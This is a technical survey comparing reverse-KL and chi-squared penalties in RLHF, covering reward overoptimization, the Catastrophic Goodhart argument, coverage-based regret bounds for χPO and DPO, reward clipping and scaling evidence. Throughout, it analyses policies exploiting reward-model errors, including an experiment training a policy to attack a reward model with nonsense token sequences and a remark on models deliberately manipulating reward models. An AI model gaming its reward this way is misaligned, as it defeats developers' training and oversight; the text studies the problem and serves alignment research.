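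Wu and colleagues analyse training that keeps collecting new preference labels. They bound the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds, and the bound grows only with log T for Jensen–Shannon, reverse KL, forward KL and mixed chi-squared. The bound contains a constant equal to the largest slope of the reshaped reward h at β = 1. This constant is at most 1 for reverse KL and mixed chi-squared but grows with u for Jensen–Shannon and forward KL, so a response that has become a thousand times likelier can make their bounds about a thousand times weaker. Each shortfall is relative to the best policy under that divergence's own penalty, so the bounds don't rank the divergences by gold reward. Because people keep labelling the policy's new responses, the reward model's errors can be corrected during training, unlike those of a frozen proxy such as Laidlaw and colleagues'.

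## Which reward errors each divergence can bound

With a frozen proxy, a drift penalty can help only by limiting how much the policy exploits the proxy's errors. Let X be a response's proxy reward minus its gold reward, shifted so that it averages zero over the reference policy's responses. The trained policy's false reward is its average X, and its gain in gold reward is its gain in proxy reward minus its false reward. The most false reward a policy can get at a given drift depends on how often the reference policy's responses have very large errors.

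### Two inequalities

Aouad and colleagues derived their bound on gold reward from an entropy inequality, and the same steps give a bound on false reward. K denotes the reverse KL.

1. For any function g of the response, the average of g under π is at most K + log E[e^g], where E averages under π_ref.
2. Set g = tX for some t > 0. Suppose the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that E[e^(tX)] ≤ e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. Large errors are then about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. This gives t·(false reward) ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
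3. Dividing by t gives the same expression as in the limit on gold reward, so the false reward is at most σ√(2K).

The chi-squared bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because X averages zero under π_ref, the false reward equals E[(u − 1)X], which is at most √E[(u − 1)²]·√E[X²]. This product is σ√χ², where σ is now the standard deviation of the errors and χ² is defined in this section without a factor of one half. The bound holds whenever the errors have finite variance.

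At a KL divergence K of 10 nats with σ = 1, the KL limit is about 4.5. The chi-squared limit is at least about 148, because chi-squared is always at least e^K − 1. The two limits nearly agree close to the reference policy, but above about 1.3 nats the KL limit is always tighter when both apply with the same σ.

Capping chi-squared also caps reverse KL. A policy with a chi-squared of at most 22,025 has a reverse KL of at most 10 nats, so both inequalities apply to it.

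| Errors under the reference policy, σ = 1 where finite | Most false reward if reverse KL ≤ 10 | Most false reward if chi-squared ≤ 22,025 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5 | At most 4.5 |
| Exponential | 12.6 | At most 12.6 |
| Power law with finite variance | No limit | At most 148 |
| Infinite variance | No limit | No limit |

The chi-squared cap is much stricter than the reverse KL cap, however. Shifting a normally distributed reward up by about 4.5 standard deviations produces a reverse KL of 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 485 million. A developer who is sure the errors are light-tailed gains nothing from this extra strictness.

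The table leaves out errors with tails between the exponential and the power law. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study tails that fall roughly like exp(−x^θ) in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. For θ below 1, reverse KL doesn't bound the error, but the paper gives a bound that grows like [log(1 + χ²)]^(1/θ), up to constants. At θ = 1/2, this bound grows like the square of log(1 + χ²), far more slowly than √χ².

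### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) bases a four-part argument about RLHF on the missing KL limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

1. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed under the reference policy. This means that the chance of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. Power laws and lognormal distributions qualify, but normal and exponential distributions don't.
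2. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. These responses score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average proxy reward.
3. The KL cost is at most about c/t times log(1/q), where q is the reference policy's chance of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, some policy has an enormous proxy reward at almost no KL.
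4. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL can hardly gain any of it.

They also show that a language model can implement this construction, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text.

As an invented example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, and let c = 10.

| Threshold | Reference policy's chance of exceeding it | New policy's chance | False reward | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
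|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 10⁷ |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 | 10⁹ |

Reverse KL falls towards zero down the table while chi-squared keeps growing.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the penalized objective has no maximum, however β is tuned. This is because Z(x) in the exact solution is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for every β when r has a heavy tail.

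Real language models have finite vocabularies and length limits, so their rewards do have a maximum, and a large enough β works. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. For such a reward, the β that works may be too large to be useful. Suppose one response in a billion has an error of 1,000 and almost all the others score zero. At β = 48, the optimal policy under reverse KL still produces that response about half the time, even though a one-point advantage makes an ordinary response only 2% likelier. Under a chi-squared penalty at β = 1, the faulty response becomes about 500 times likelier, but its probability is still only one in two million. A rare response with a real one-point advantage becomes 1.5 times likelier.

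The word "catastrophic" is a bit misleading, because in this construction the true reward ends up about where it started. The developer loses the benefit of training, but the model doesn't get much worse. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think KL and reward will more likely both grow. Training by trial and error would also be unlikely to find a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion samples.

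Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β raises true reward without limit. That would rule out overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors aren't independent of true reward.

One of their examples shows how much independence between the error and the true reward matters. The true reward is standard normal, and the error is zero unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a variance of 4. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from that range, so hard optimization can't push the true reward above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it should be 1 because the highest scores come from the top of the range.) Light tails therefore limit false reward at each level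 of drift, but they don't prevent gold reward from falling.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat responses both looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random text was ambiguous.

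They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for the chat model, and the chat model gave it a probability of around e^(−1340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.4 nats and an average reward only 0.026 higher. That is very little reward for so much KL, unlike the exploits in the theorem, which need little KL.

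These measurements are reassuring, but they describe the tails of the reward, which are only suggestive evidence about the tails of the error. The sample is also small. At 10 nats, a policy can draw all its responses from a set that made up 1 in 22,000 of the reference policy's output, and a sample of 16,000 would probably contain at most one or two responses from that set. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

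More recently, Zhang and colleagues also describe open reward models as often looking light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but turns a score of 3 into 6,561 at the 8th power. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result and measured gold reward with a stronger reward model. Under a reverse KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. (The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and higher orders punish large ratios more.)

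Every run used a penalty coefficient of 1, which makes the reverse KL penalty very weak when scores reach the thousands, so the experiment doesn't test a well-tuned baseline. Its results do agree with the theory about which penalty fails first.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy to attack a reward model with token sequences that didn't have to make sense. Rewards had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell only under KL. This is the best evidence that a real reward model can have something like a heavy tail. But the policy was trained to find such sequences, in an artificial setup where the reward model wasn't given the prompt. The penalty coefficient was also fixed at 1 again.

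### A lower bound on true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the chi-squared inequality to a proxy that correlates with the true reward. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the reference policy's behaviour. With gains measured from the reference policy, their theorem is

(gold gain)/σ_gold ≥ (1/r)·[(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

where σ_gold and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. To prove it, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1. The rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled gold reward then has variance 1 − r². Treating this difference as the error in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives the theorem.

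Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 4. The deduction is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so a policy that raises the proxy by more than 1.2 standard deviations must also raise the true reward. The proxy gain can be at most √χ² = 2 standard deviations, and at that maximum the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 1 standard deviation.

The theorem can guarantee that training did no harm. The reference policy makes the right-hand side zero, so a policy that maximizes it can't have a lower true reward than the reference policy. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive. In these problems, much of the proxy's variation is between situations the policy can't choose. Chat is similar, because the user supplies the prompt. For r = 0.8, the right-hand side can be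 positive only if more than 36% of the proxy's variance is between responses to the same prompt.

The certificate also fails quickly as drift grows. At 10 nats and r = 0.8, a policy would have to raise the proxy by at least 89 standard deviations to be certified, but a normally distributed proxy can rise by at most 4.5. For a normal proxy, the theorem can't certify any policy beyond about 2.8 nats at r = 0.8, or about 6.5 nats at r = 0.99. If the errors are sub-Gaussian, replacing Cauchy–Schwarz with the entropy inequality gives a KL version of the certificate. This version requires a proxy gain of only 2.7 standard deviations at 10 nats and r = 0.8. So the theorem is a reason to prefer chi-squared mainly when errors are heavy-tailed or drift is small.

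A developer also needs to know r, which requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 1 − ε if the proxy's mean squared error on those responses is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance. Their theorem then suggests a penalty on √χ² with coefficient σ_proxy·√(1 − r²). In their language-model experiment, they penalized χ² rather than √χ², so that coefficient doesn't apply directly.

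### Clipping the reward instead

If heavy tails are the problem, a developer could cap the reward and keep reverse KL. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The cap has to apply to each response's reward, because a cap on only the average would still allow a policy to reach that average through rare, extreme scores.

In the earlier three-response example, a cap does about as well as changing the divergence. The plain, good and rare responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the table compares optimal policies at a reverse KL of 1.75 nats.

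| Training objective | Gold reward if the rare response is worth −1 | Gold reward if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Reverse KL, proxy capped at 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Reverse KL, proxy capped at 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 0.86 | 0.92 |

A single cap ignores the differences between prompts. A developer could instead sample reference responses to each prompt and cap the proxy reward at the 99th percentile of their scores. At least 1% of the reference policy's output then ties for the top score, and the reverse KL optimum multiplies the probability of all those responses by the same factor. That factor can't exceed 100, so chi-squared can't exceed 99, whatever β is. The false reward is at most about 10 standard deviations of the error, even if the error follows a power law with finite variance. Clipping with reverse KL can give the same kind of guarantee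 as a chi-squared penalty, although estimating the percentile takes hundreds of samples per prompt.

An arbitrary cap on the errors guarantees much less. If the errors lie in an interval of width R, they are sub-Gaussian with parameter R/2, and the KL limit is (R/2)·√(2K). When K exceeds 2 nats, this limit is larger than R, so it adds nothing to the bound the interval already gives.

Clipping also discards information when high scores are correct. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, it would learn to ignore huge gains and losses. Chat answers probably differ less in value, but the loss can still be noticeable. In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, capping the proxy at 0.5 raises gold reward at 0.5 nats from 0.31 to 0.45 when the proxy is wrong, and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.53 when the proxy is right.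 Mixed chi-squared raises it less in the first case (to 0.37) and lowers it less in the second (to 0.59).

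## Coverage guarantees and measured overoptimization

The bounds on false reward take the proxy's errors as given. In practice, those errors depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from and which responses they contained. Huang and colleagues account for both in a theorem about χPO. Pick any policy as a comparator, and define regret as the comparator's average true reward minus the trained policy's. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for a suitable β, χPO's regret is at most of order

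V_max·e^(2R_max)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and R_max is the range of the true reward. Π is the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is its size. V_max is a cap on how much the implicit reward, β·(u + log u), can differ between two responses to the same prompt.

### Covering one policy or all of them

The factor √(C/n) is easy to interpret when there is one prompt and the comparator always gives the same response. If the reference policy gives that response with probability p, then C = 1/p, and the response appears about 2np times in n comparisons. √(C/n) equals 1/√(np), so it shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of appearances, as the error of an average does.

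A single-policy guarantee is a bound that depends on the data only through the comparator's C, while an all-policy guarantee depends on the largest C of any policy in Π. Suppose the comparator has C = 2, but Π also contains a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response, so its C is one million. With 100,000 comparisons, √(C/n) is 0.0045 for the first policy and 3.2 for the second. A method with only an all-policy guarantee might do badly here because the reward model could overrate the rare response, and the guarantee doesn't rule out training the policy to give it.

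*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* states an all-policy guarantee for DPO in terms of the largest coverage coefficient in the policy class. That coefficient can be very large because the class must contain the reverse KL optimum, whose ratios can grow exponentially as β falls.

### How the penalty cancels the error

The proof has three steps.

1. χPO fits its implicit reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. For pairs of responses from the reference policy, the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps is at most ε² = 128·R_max²·e^(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/n.
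2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error for responses from another policy is at most a·√C, where C is that policy's coverage coefficient and a = 2ε·V_max/R_max. Moving away from the reference data therefore has a price, and chi-squared sets it.
3. The trained policy maximizes its implicit reward minus the mixed penalty. Apart from a constant, the penalty takes away at least βC/2. The error that the policy might exploit, less this penalty, is a·√C − βC/2, which never exceeds a²/(2β) however large C becomes.

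The rest of the regret comes from the comparator. Its reward may be underestimated by a·√C, and its penalty is at most about βC. Setting β = a/√C for the comparator's C makes every term proportional to a·√C, which gives the theorem.

With reverse KL, the proof fails at the third step. Take a = 0.01 and β = 0.01, and suppose the trained policy has C = 10,000. The possible error is 1, the whole reward scale. The chi-squared penalty is about 50, but the reverse KL penalty is at most β·log C, or 0.09. This shows only that the same proof doesn't work for DPO. Huang and colleagues need an example to show that DPO can do worse.

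### A problem that no β solves

Their example extends the four-response problem, in which mixed chi-squared had the higher peak when the proxy was wrong. It has two equally common prompts, each with four responses. The reference policy gives the safe response half the time and each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n). On one prompt, the safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. On the other prompt, the safe response has a small reward, log 2/(2·log n), and the rest have a reward of 0. The comparator always gives the safe response, so C = 2.

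With probability at least 6%, neither rare response appears in the data. (The comparisons fail to distinguish the two rare responses more often, about 37% of the time for large n, because only comparisons on the first prompt matter.) The reward model then picks the wrong rare response. If β is at most 1/(2·log n), DPO gives that response too often, and its regret is at least 1/16. If β is larger, DPO can't learn enough from the small reward on the other prompt, and its regret is at least log 2/(16·log n). χPO's regret falls much faster, at a rate of 1/√n.

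This is the strongest theoretical argument that the divergence matters after tuning, because it covers every β. But it is about rates, and the regrets themselves can be small. The table gives the lowest regret each exact optimum reaches over all β when the reward model has picked the wrong response.

| Comparisons | Reverse KL | Mixed chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
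| 100,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 |

At 100,000 comparisons, reverse KL has about 40 times as much regret but still achieves 94% of the comparator's gain over the reference policy. The reward on the second prompt also shrinks as n grows, so the rows are for different problems. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction doesn't show that DPO fails to converge at larger β.

The argument also relies on adversarial tie-breaking. Two reward functions fit the data equally well, and the proof assumes that training picks the wrong one. If a coin flip decided instead, the chosen rare response would be worth 0.5 on average, the same as the safe one, and DPO's average regret would go to zero as β fell. A guarantee that must hold with high probability would still fail, because training would pick the wrong function half the time. In a neural reward model, the starting weights and the optimizer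 determine how such ties are broken. They may lead to middling scores for unfamiliar text, or to higher scores for a feature such as length that rare responses have in excess.

The restricted reward class matters for a similar reason. It contains only the two functions, each of which gives one unseen response the top score. A learner with more options could rate both rare responses as average.

Some researchers add an imitation term to the DPO loss to reward the policy for giving responses that the reference policy gives. This popular fix fails on the same problem because the term can't distinguish the construction's two candidate policies, which have the same imitation loss. Earlier single-policy guarantees for this method assumed a convex set of reward functions or policies, which neural networks don't provide.

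### Checking the premises against practice

Huang and colleagues assume that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy. Developers often use comparisons collected earlier from other models, as Huang and colleagues did themselves in the experiment where χPO and DPO tied at their best settings. Coverage then has to be measured against the policy that produced the data. Suppose the reference policy gives a response 10% of the time, but the response makes up only 0.01% of the data. If training raises its probability to 20%, the penalty is based on a ratio of 2, although the response is now 2,000 times as common as in the data. The chi-squared penalty therefore no longer matches the error it is meant to cancel. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) keeps the two policies separate and notes that several recent analyses treat them as one.

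Realizability means that Π contains the exact optimum for the true reward under the mixed penalty. This requires that a true reward exists and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee, however much data it gets. To handle bad labels, *SquareχPO* replaces χPO's loss with a bounded one and proves a guarantee when a fraction α of the labels is arbitrary. Its bound has an extra term, of order e^(2R_max)·(V_max/R_max)·√(C·α), that more data can't remove. With 1% bad labels, R_max = 1, V_max = 2 and C = 2, that term is about 2 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

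The cap on implicit reward is easy to violate. At β = 0.05 and V_max = 2, a response that has become 1,000 times likelier breaks it, with an implicit reward about 50 above that of an unchanged response. A developer could in principle discard every policy that breaks the cap, but would have to check all pairs of responses to do so. Huang and colleagues also analyse a version with a separate reward model, which removes V_max from the bound. This version needs a slightly smoothed chi-squared penalty, and its bound has extra terms for a limited supply of prompts and for imperfect optimization.

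χPO's own theorem has no term for imperfect optimization, because it describes the policy that minimizes the loss exactly. DPO did best after about half an epoch in their experiment, at an unfinished policy that this kind of theory doesn't describe. Most of the χPO runs also used a weaker divergence than chi-squared. According to Huang and colleagues, the same methods would give that divergence a guarantee that improves more slowly with n, but they don't write out the proof.

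Finally, the guarantee assumes a suitable β. The theorem's β is proportional to 1/√C, so competing with a comparator 10 nats from the reference policy requires a β about 105 times smaller than competing with one whose C is 2. A developer who doesn't know C can set β from n and the other constants, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues prove that in one common setting a single β achieves the √C bound for every comparator. They note in a footnote that it is unclear how to choose this β from data, since it depends on the unknown true reward. χPO's guarantee therefore still depends on tuning, although its measured sensitivity to β was lower than DPO's.

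### The size of the guarantee

Since log C is never smaller than reverse KL, a comparator with a reverse KL of 10 nats has a C of at least e^10, or about 22,000. The table assumes n = 100,000, R_max = 1 and V_max = 2, and omits the log(|Π|/δ) factor and the leading constant.

| Comparator | C | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| The reference policy itself | 1 | 0.05 |
| The safe response in the construction | 2 | 0.07 |
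| 5 nats away | At least 148 | At least 0.57 |
| 10 nats away | At least 22,000 | At least 6.9 |
| 10 nats away, with normally distributed log-ratios | 485 million | About 1,000 |

True reward runs from 0 to 1, so regret can't exceed 1, and a bound of 6.9 gives no information. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about 4.8 million comparisons.

The omitted factors make the bound much looser. The constant in Huang and colleagues' appendix is 68, which raises even the first row to 3.2. If we count every setting of a billion 16-bit weights as a separate policy, log |Π| is about 11 billion, and its square root multiplies the bound by another 100,000. This count is crude because many settings give nearly the same policy, but nobody knows the right number for a language model.

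R_max = 1 is also a generous assumption, because it means that people prefer the best response to the worst only 73% of the time. If they prefer it 95% of the time, R_max is about 3, and with V_max = 6 the factor in front of the square root rises from 15 to 2,400. The factor grows exponentially with R_max because when nearly everyone makes the same choice, their choices give little information about the size of the reward gap. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* shows that training on accurate ratings of the gap, in addition to the choices, removes this exponential dependence.

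This doesn't show that χPO fails, because the theorem covers the worst problem with a given C, n and |Π|, in which the reward model's errors fall exactly where the policy moves. The coefficient C also treats each text as a separate item, so a summary with one word changed counts as a new response that the data give no information about, but a real reward model generalizes between similar texts. Suppose the true reward depended only on a response's length and politeness, and the reward model used only those two features. It could estimate their effects accurately from 100,000 comparisons and score a one-in-a-billion response correctly, even though a policy that always gave that response would have a C of a billion.

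*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a second measure of coverage that allows for this. It compares how much two candidate reward functions can differ on a response with how much they typically differ on the data. When the candidates share features, the measure can be small even if C is huge. Huang and colleagues say that their proof does not seem able to give bounds of this kind.

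The same looseness weakens the case against DPO. Its guarantee is worse than χPO's, but both upper bounds are vacuous at realistic drifts, so comparing them doesn't establish which method achieves higher reward.

### Sharper theory for reverse KL

Later theory partly restores the case for reverse KL. Zhao and colleagues subtract an uncertainty bonus, which is larger where data are scarce, from each response's estimated reward, and then apply an ordinary reverse KL penalty. They prove that this method needs about C/(β·ε) samples, where C is a single-policy coverage term, to get within ε of the best achievable value of reward minus penalty. They also show that no algorithm can avoid the factor of C in the hardest cases. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise describes single-policy coverage as both necessary and sufficient.

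A short argument extends the idea to true reward. Let Γ be the bonus, chosen so that the reduced estimate is never above the true reward and never more than 2Γ below it. The trained policy's true reward is then at least its average reduced estimate. Since the policy maximizes that estimate minus the KL penalty, its regret is at most

2·(the comparator's average Γ) + β·KL(comparator‖π_ref).

Both terms depend only on the comparator, and the second vanishes as β falls. So a reverse KL penalty can have a single-policy guarantee if the reward estimate is already pessimistic. χPO's theoretical advantage is over DPO and other methods that use the estimated reward without adjusting it. χPO is also attractive in practice because it needs no bonus, which Huang and colleagues say nobody can compute faithfully for a large language model. Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic and point to heuristic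 estimates for neural networks.

The evidence against reverse KL without a bonus has become somewhat stronger. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) addresses an earlier conjecture that optimizing the plain reward estimate under a KL penalty fails when the data cover only the best policy. It constructs such a failure with a single decision, as in chat, but the learner observes rewards instead of preferences.

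Zhao and colleagues also show that for strongly convex f, a family that includes chi-squared but not reverse KL, about 1/(β·ε) samples are enough, with no bonus and no coverage condition. This is possible because they measure success by reward minus penalty, and a strong penalty keeps both the best policy and the learned one close to the reference, where the data are good. To bound regret in true reward against a distant comparator, we have to add back the comparator's penalty, which is about βC/2. The regret is then at most about log|Π|/(βn) + βC/2, and the best β makes this √(2C·log|Π|/n). This bound depends on the coverage C and has the same rate as the χPO theorem.

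Their simulations use small decision problems and images of handwritten digits. The shortfall depended on how well the data covered the best policy under reverse KL, but hardly at all under chi-squared. But each shortfall is relative to that penalty's own objective, so the experiments don't compare the two penalties on true reward.

Results for forward KL are a reason to interpret these rates cautiously. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves that pessimistic learning with a forward KL penalty also needs only about 1/ε samples. Forward KL hardly restrains rare responses with inflated scores, so the protection in this case has to come from the pessimistic reward estimate.

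### What new data change

All these results assume a fixed dataset. A developer who can't get new labels but can sample from the policy during training gains a little, because they can estimate reverse KL directly from the samples. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses unlabelled samples in this way, and its guarantee requires coverage only of policies within a certain reverse KL of the reference. The paper also warns that such a limit doesn't bound the density ratio. The narrow policy in an earlier example had a reverse KL of only 0.37, but it made one response 665 times more likely than the reference did.

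Collecting new labels helps more than changing the divergence. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds how well responses from a policy trained on an imperfect reward cover those of the best policy under the true reward, with a reverse KL penalty in both cases. The coverage coefficient is at most the square of the average of exp(|error|/β). With β = 0.1 and errors of 0.1 everywhere, it is at most 7.4, so labels on the current policy's responses would also cover the kinds of responses the best policy gives. With errors of 0.5, the limit is about 22,000. Once the errors are about the size of β or smaller, new labels can correct what remains, whichever divergence the penalty uses. This agrees with the analysis by Wu and colleagues, in which the divergence affects only a constant.

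A policy that is sampled for new training data may stop giving the best response before anyone has labelled it. Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind χPO) construct such a collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. The probability of the best response falls to order e^(−1/(4√ε)), where ε is the target accuracy of training. For ε = 0.0001, that is about one in 70 billion. New labels would not help, because the policy would never sample a response that rare.

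### Linking the theorem to measurement

The coverage theory would matter more to developers if coverage predicted when gold reward starts to fall. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* makes the proposed link explicit by treating the coverage coefficient as a factor that amplifies the reward model's training error. It measures the coefficient relative to the reward model's training data, with the option of separate factors for new prompts and new responses.

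Reverse KL and C both rise during training, so within one set of runs either would seem to predict the downturn. A test would need runs that reach the same KL with different values of C, which researchers can get by training with different divergences or comparing best-of-n with PPO. If the theory is right, runs that peak at different KLs should peak at more similar values of C. Changing which model generated the compared responses should also move the peak, even with the reference policy and the penalty unchanged. More data should help only slowly, because the bound on the error depends on C/n. Four times as many comparisons allow four times the C at the same error, which adds only 1.4 to log C.

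For long responses, a high percentile of the log-ratio could again replace C, with the ratio now taken relative to the model that generated the comparisons.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest evidence is from Dai and colleagues, who found that a proxy agreed with the gold model more often when responses used only tokens supported by the proxy's training data. That connects coverage to the reward model's accuracy, but not to the point at which gold reward starts to fall.

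## From synthetic gold reward models to frontier-scale training

The largest policy in any of the chi-squared comparisons had 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues, whose sweep of the KL penalty started the dispute, used policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, a gold reward model of 6 billion, and proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion. By comparison, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token. Commercial training also differs from these experiments in ways other than size, and some of those differences could favor one divergence over another.

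### What gold-model experiments leave out

The gold model usually resembles the proxy. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models with an added scoring layer, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason synthetic results might not transfer. If both models overrate the same strange text, the exploit looks like an improvement. This hides some harm under every penalty, and the most under whichever penalty allows the most exploitation. If the advocates of chi-squared are right, that penalty is reverse KL, and gold-model studies understate the advantage of chi-squared. The KL run that GPT-4o-mini rejected and Laidlaw and colleagues' gold model almost accepted may be an example.

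The effect of noiseless labels is harder to judge. Gao and colleagues chose them after finding that sampled labels gave noisier results. Noiseless labels indicate which response is better but not by how much, so the spacing of the proxy's scores depends largely on the network and how it was trained. Changing the divergence works by compressing or stretching the top of that scale. The experiment could therefore favor either penalty, depending on how the proxy's training happened to space its scores.

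Adding random noise to the labels wouldn't reproduce human error, because people often make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that labelers may choose answers that only appear to do what the labelers wanted, and that the paper's setup doesn't capture this gap between labels and intent. If people overrate a confident tone, the error affects common responses as well as rare ones. In the four-response example, chi-squared did worse than reverse KL when the error was of this kind. Human labels could therefore shrink an advantage measured with a gold model.

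Most of these experiments also freeze the proxy, while a developer can collect new labels and retrain it. Gao and colleagues extend their PPO formula to this case. Suppose there are k rounds, each moving the policy a distance d/k, where d is again the square root of KL. If the formula's constants stay the same and the distances add up, gold reward is higher than in a single round by

b·d·log k.

The peak becomes k times as high because each round can go as far as a single run could before peaking. They expect this to fail beyond some number of rounds but didn't test it. Still, retraining removes some of the errors that a penalty is meant to guard against, so choosing the right penalty probably matters less than experiments with a frozen proxy suggest.

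Chi-squared can become too large to compute on long transcripts, a practical problem that does not appear with short, single-turn answers. At the earlier rate of 0.05 per token, it reaches about 10²¹² over a 10,000-token transcript, while reverse KL is only about 250 nats. The largest number that ordinary training arithmetic can hold is about 10³⁸. A developer would have to cap the penalty, apply it token by token or replace it with its logarithm, and each change gives a penalty with different properties from the one in the theorems.

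### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues trained both policies against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. For a given number of training steps, the larger policy had drifted less.

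They suggest that a larger model may start out better at modeling how people write, without optimizing the reward any harder. If so, the reward model determines the KL at which gold reward peaks, and a developer could find that KL with a small policy and stop the large one there. Tuning a reverse KL baseline would then take much less compute.

The comparison covered only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, so it is weak evidence for this. It also used only KL, so the two policies could have had quite different values of chi-squared at their peaks. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating their formulas to models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, because their own models were not capable enough to do so.

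### How much drift more data can support

Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters. Their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and came from a different model family, which makes them somewhat less likely to share the gold model's mistakes. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chat site, sampled 600 responses to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n and the exact reverse KL solution.

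With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √log M plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward under best-of-n, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square-root curve when the labels were sampled from a Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. Returns therefore clearly diminish fast, but the square root is less certain, although tests on the two larger proxies with noiseless labels did favor it.

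Their theory combines this with the limit on drift. Gold reward can grow roughly like √min(log M, K), where K is the KL budget, so a developer should set K near log(pM), where p is again the chance that a response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The effect of ten times as much data follows directly:

log(10pM) − log(pM) = log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

In best-of-n, 2.3 more nats means sampling about ten times as many responses. Raising pM from 3,000 to 30,000 increases the attainable gold reward by only about 13%. Even 13% may be too high, because the rate that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable contains √M instead of M, which would justify only 1.15 extra nats.

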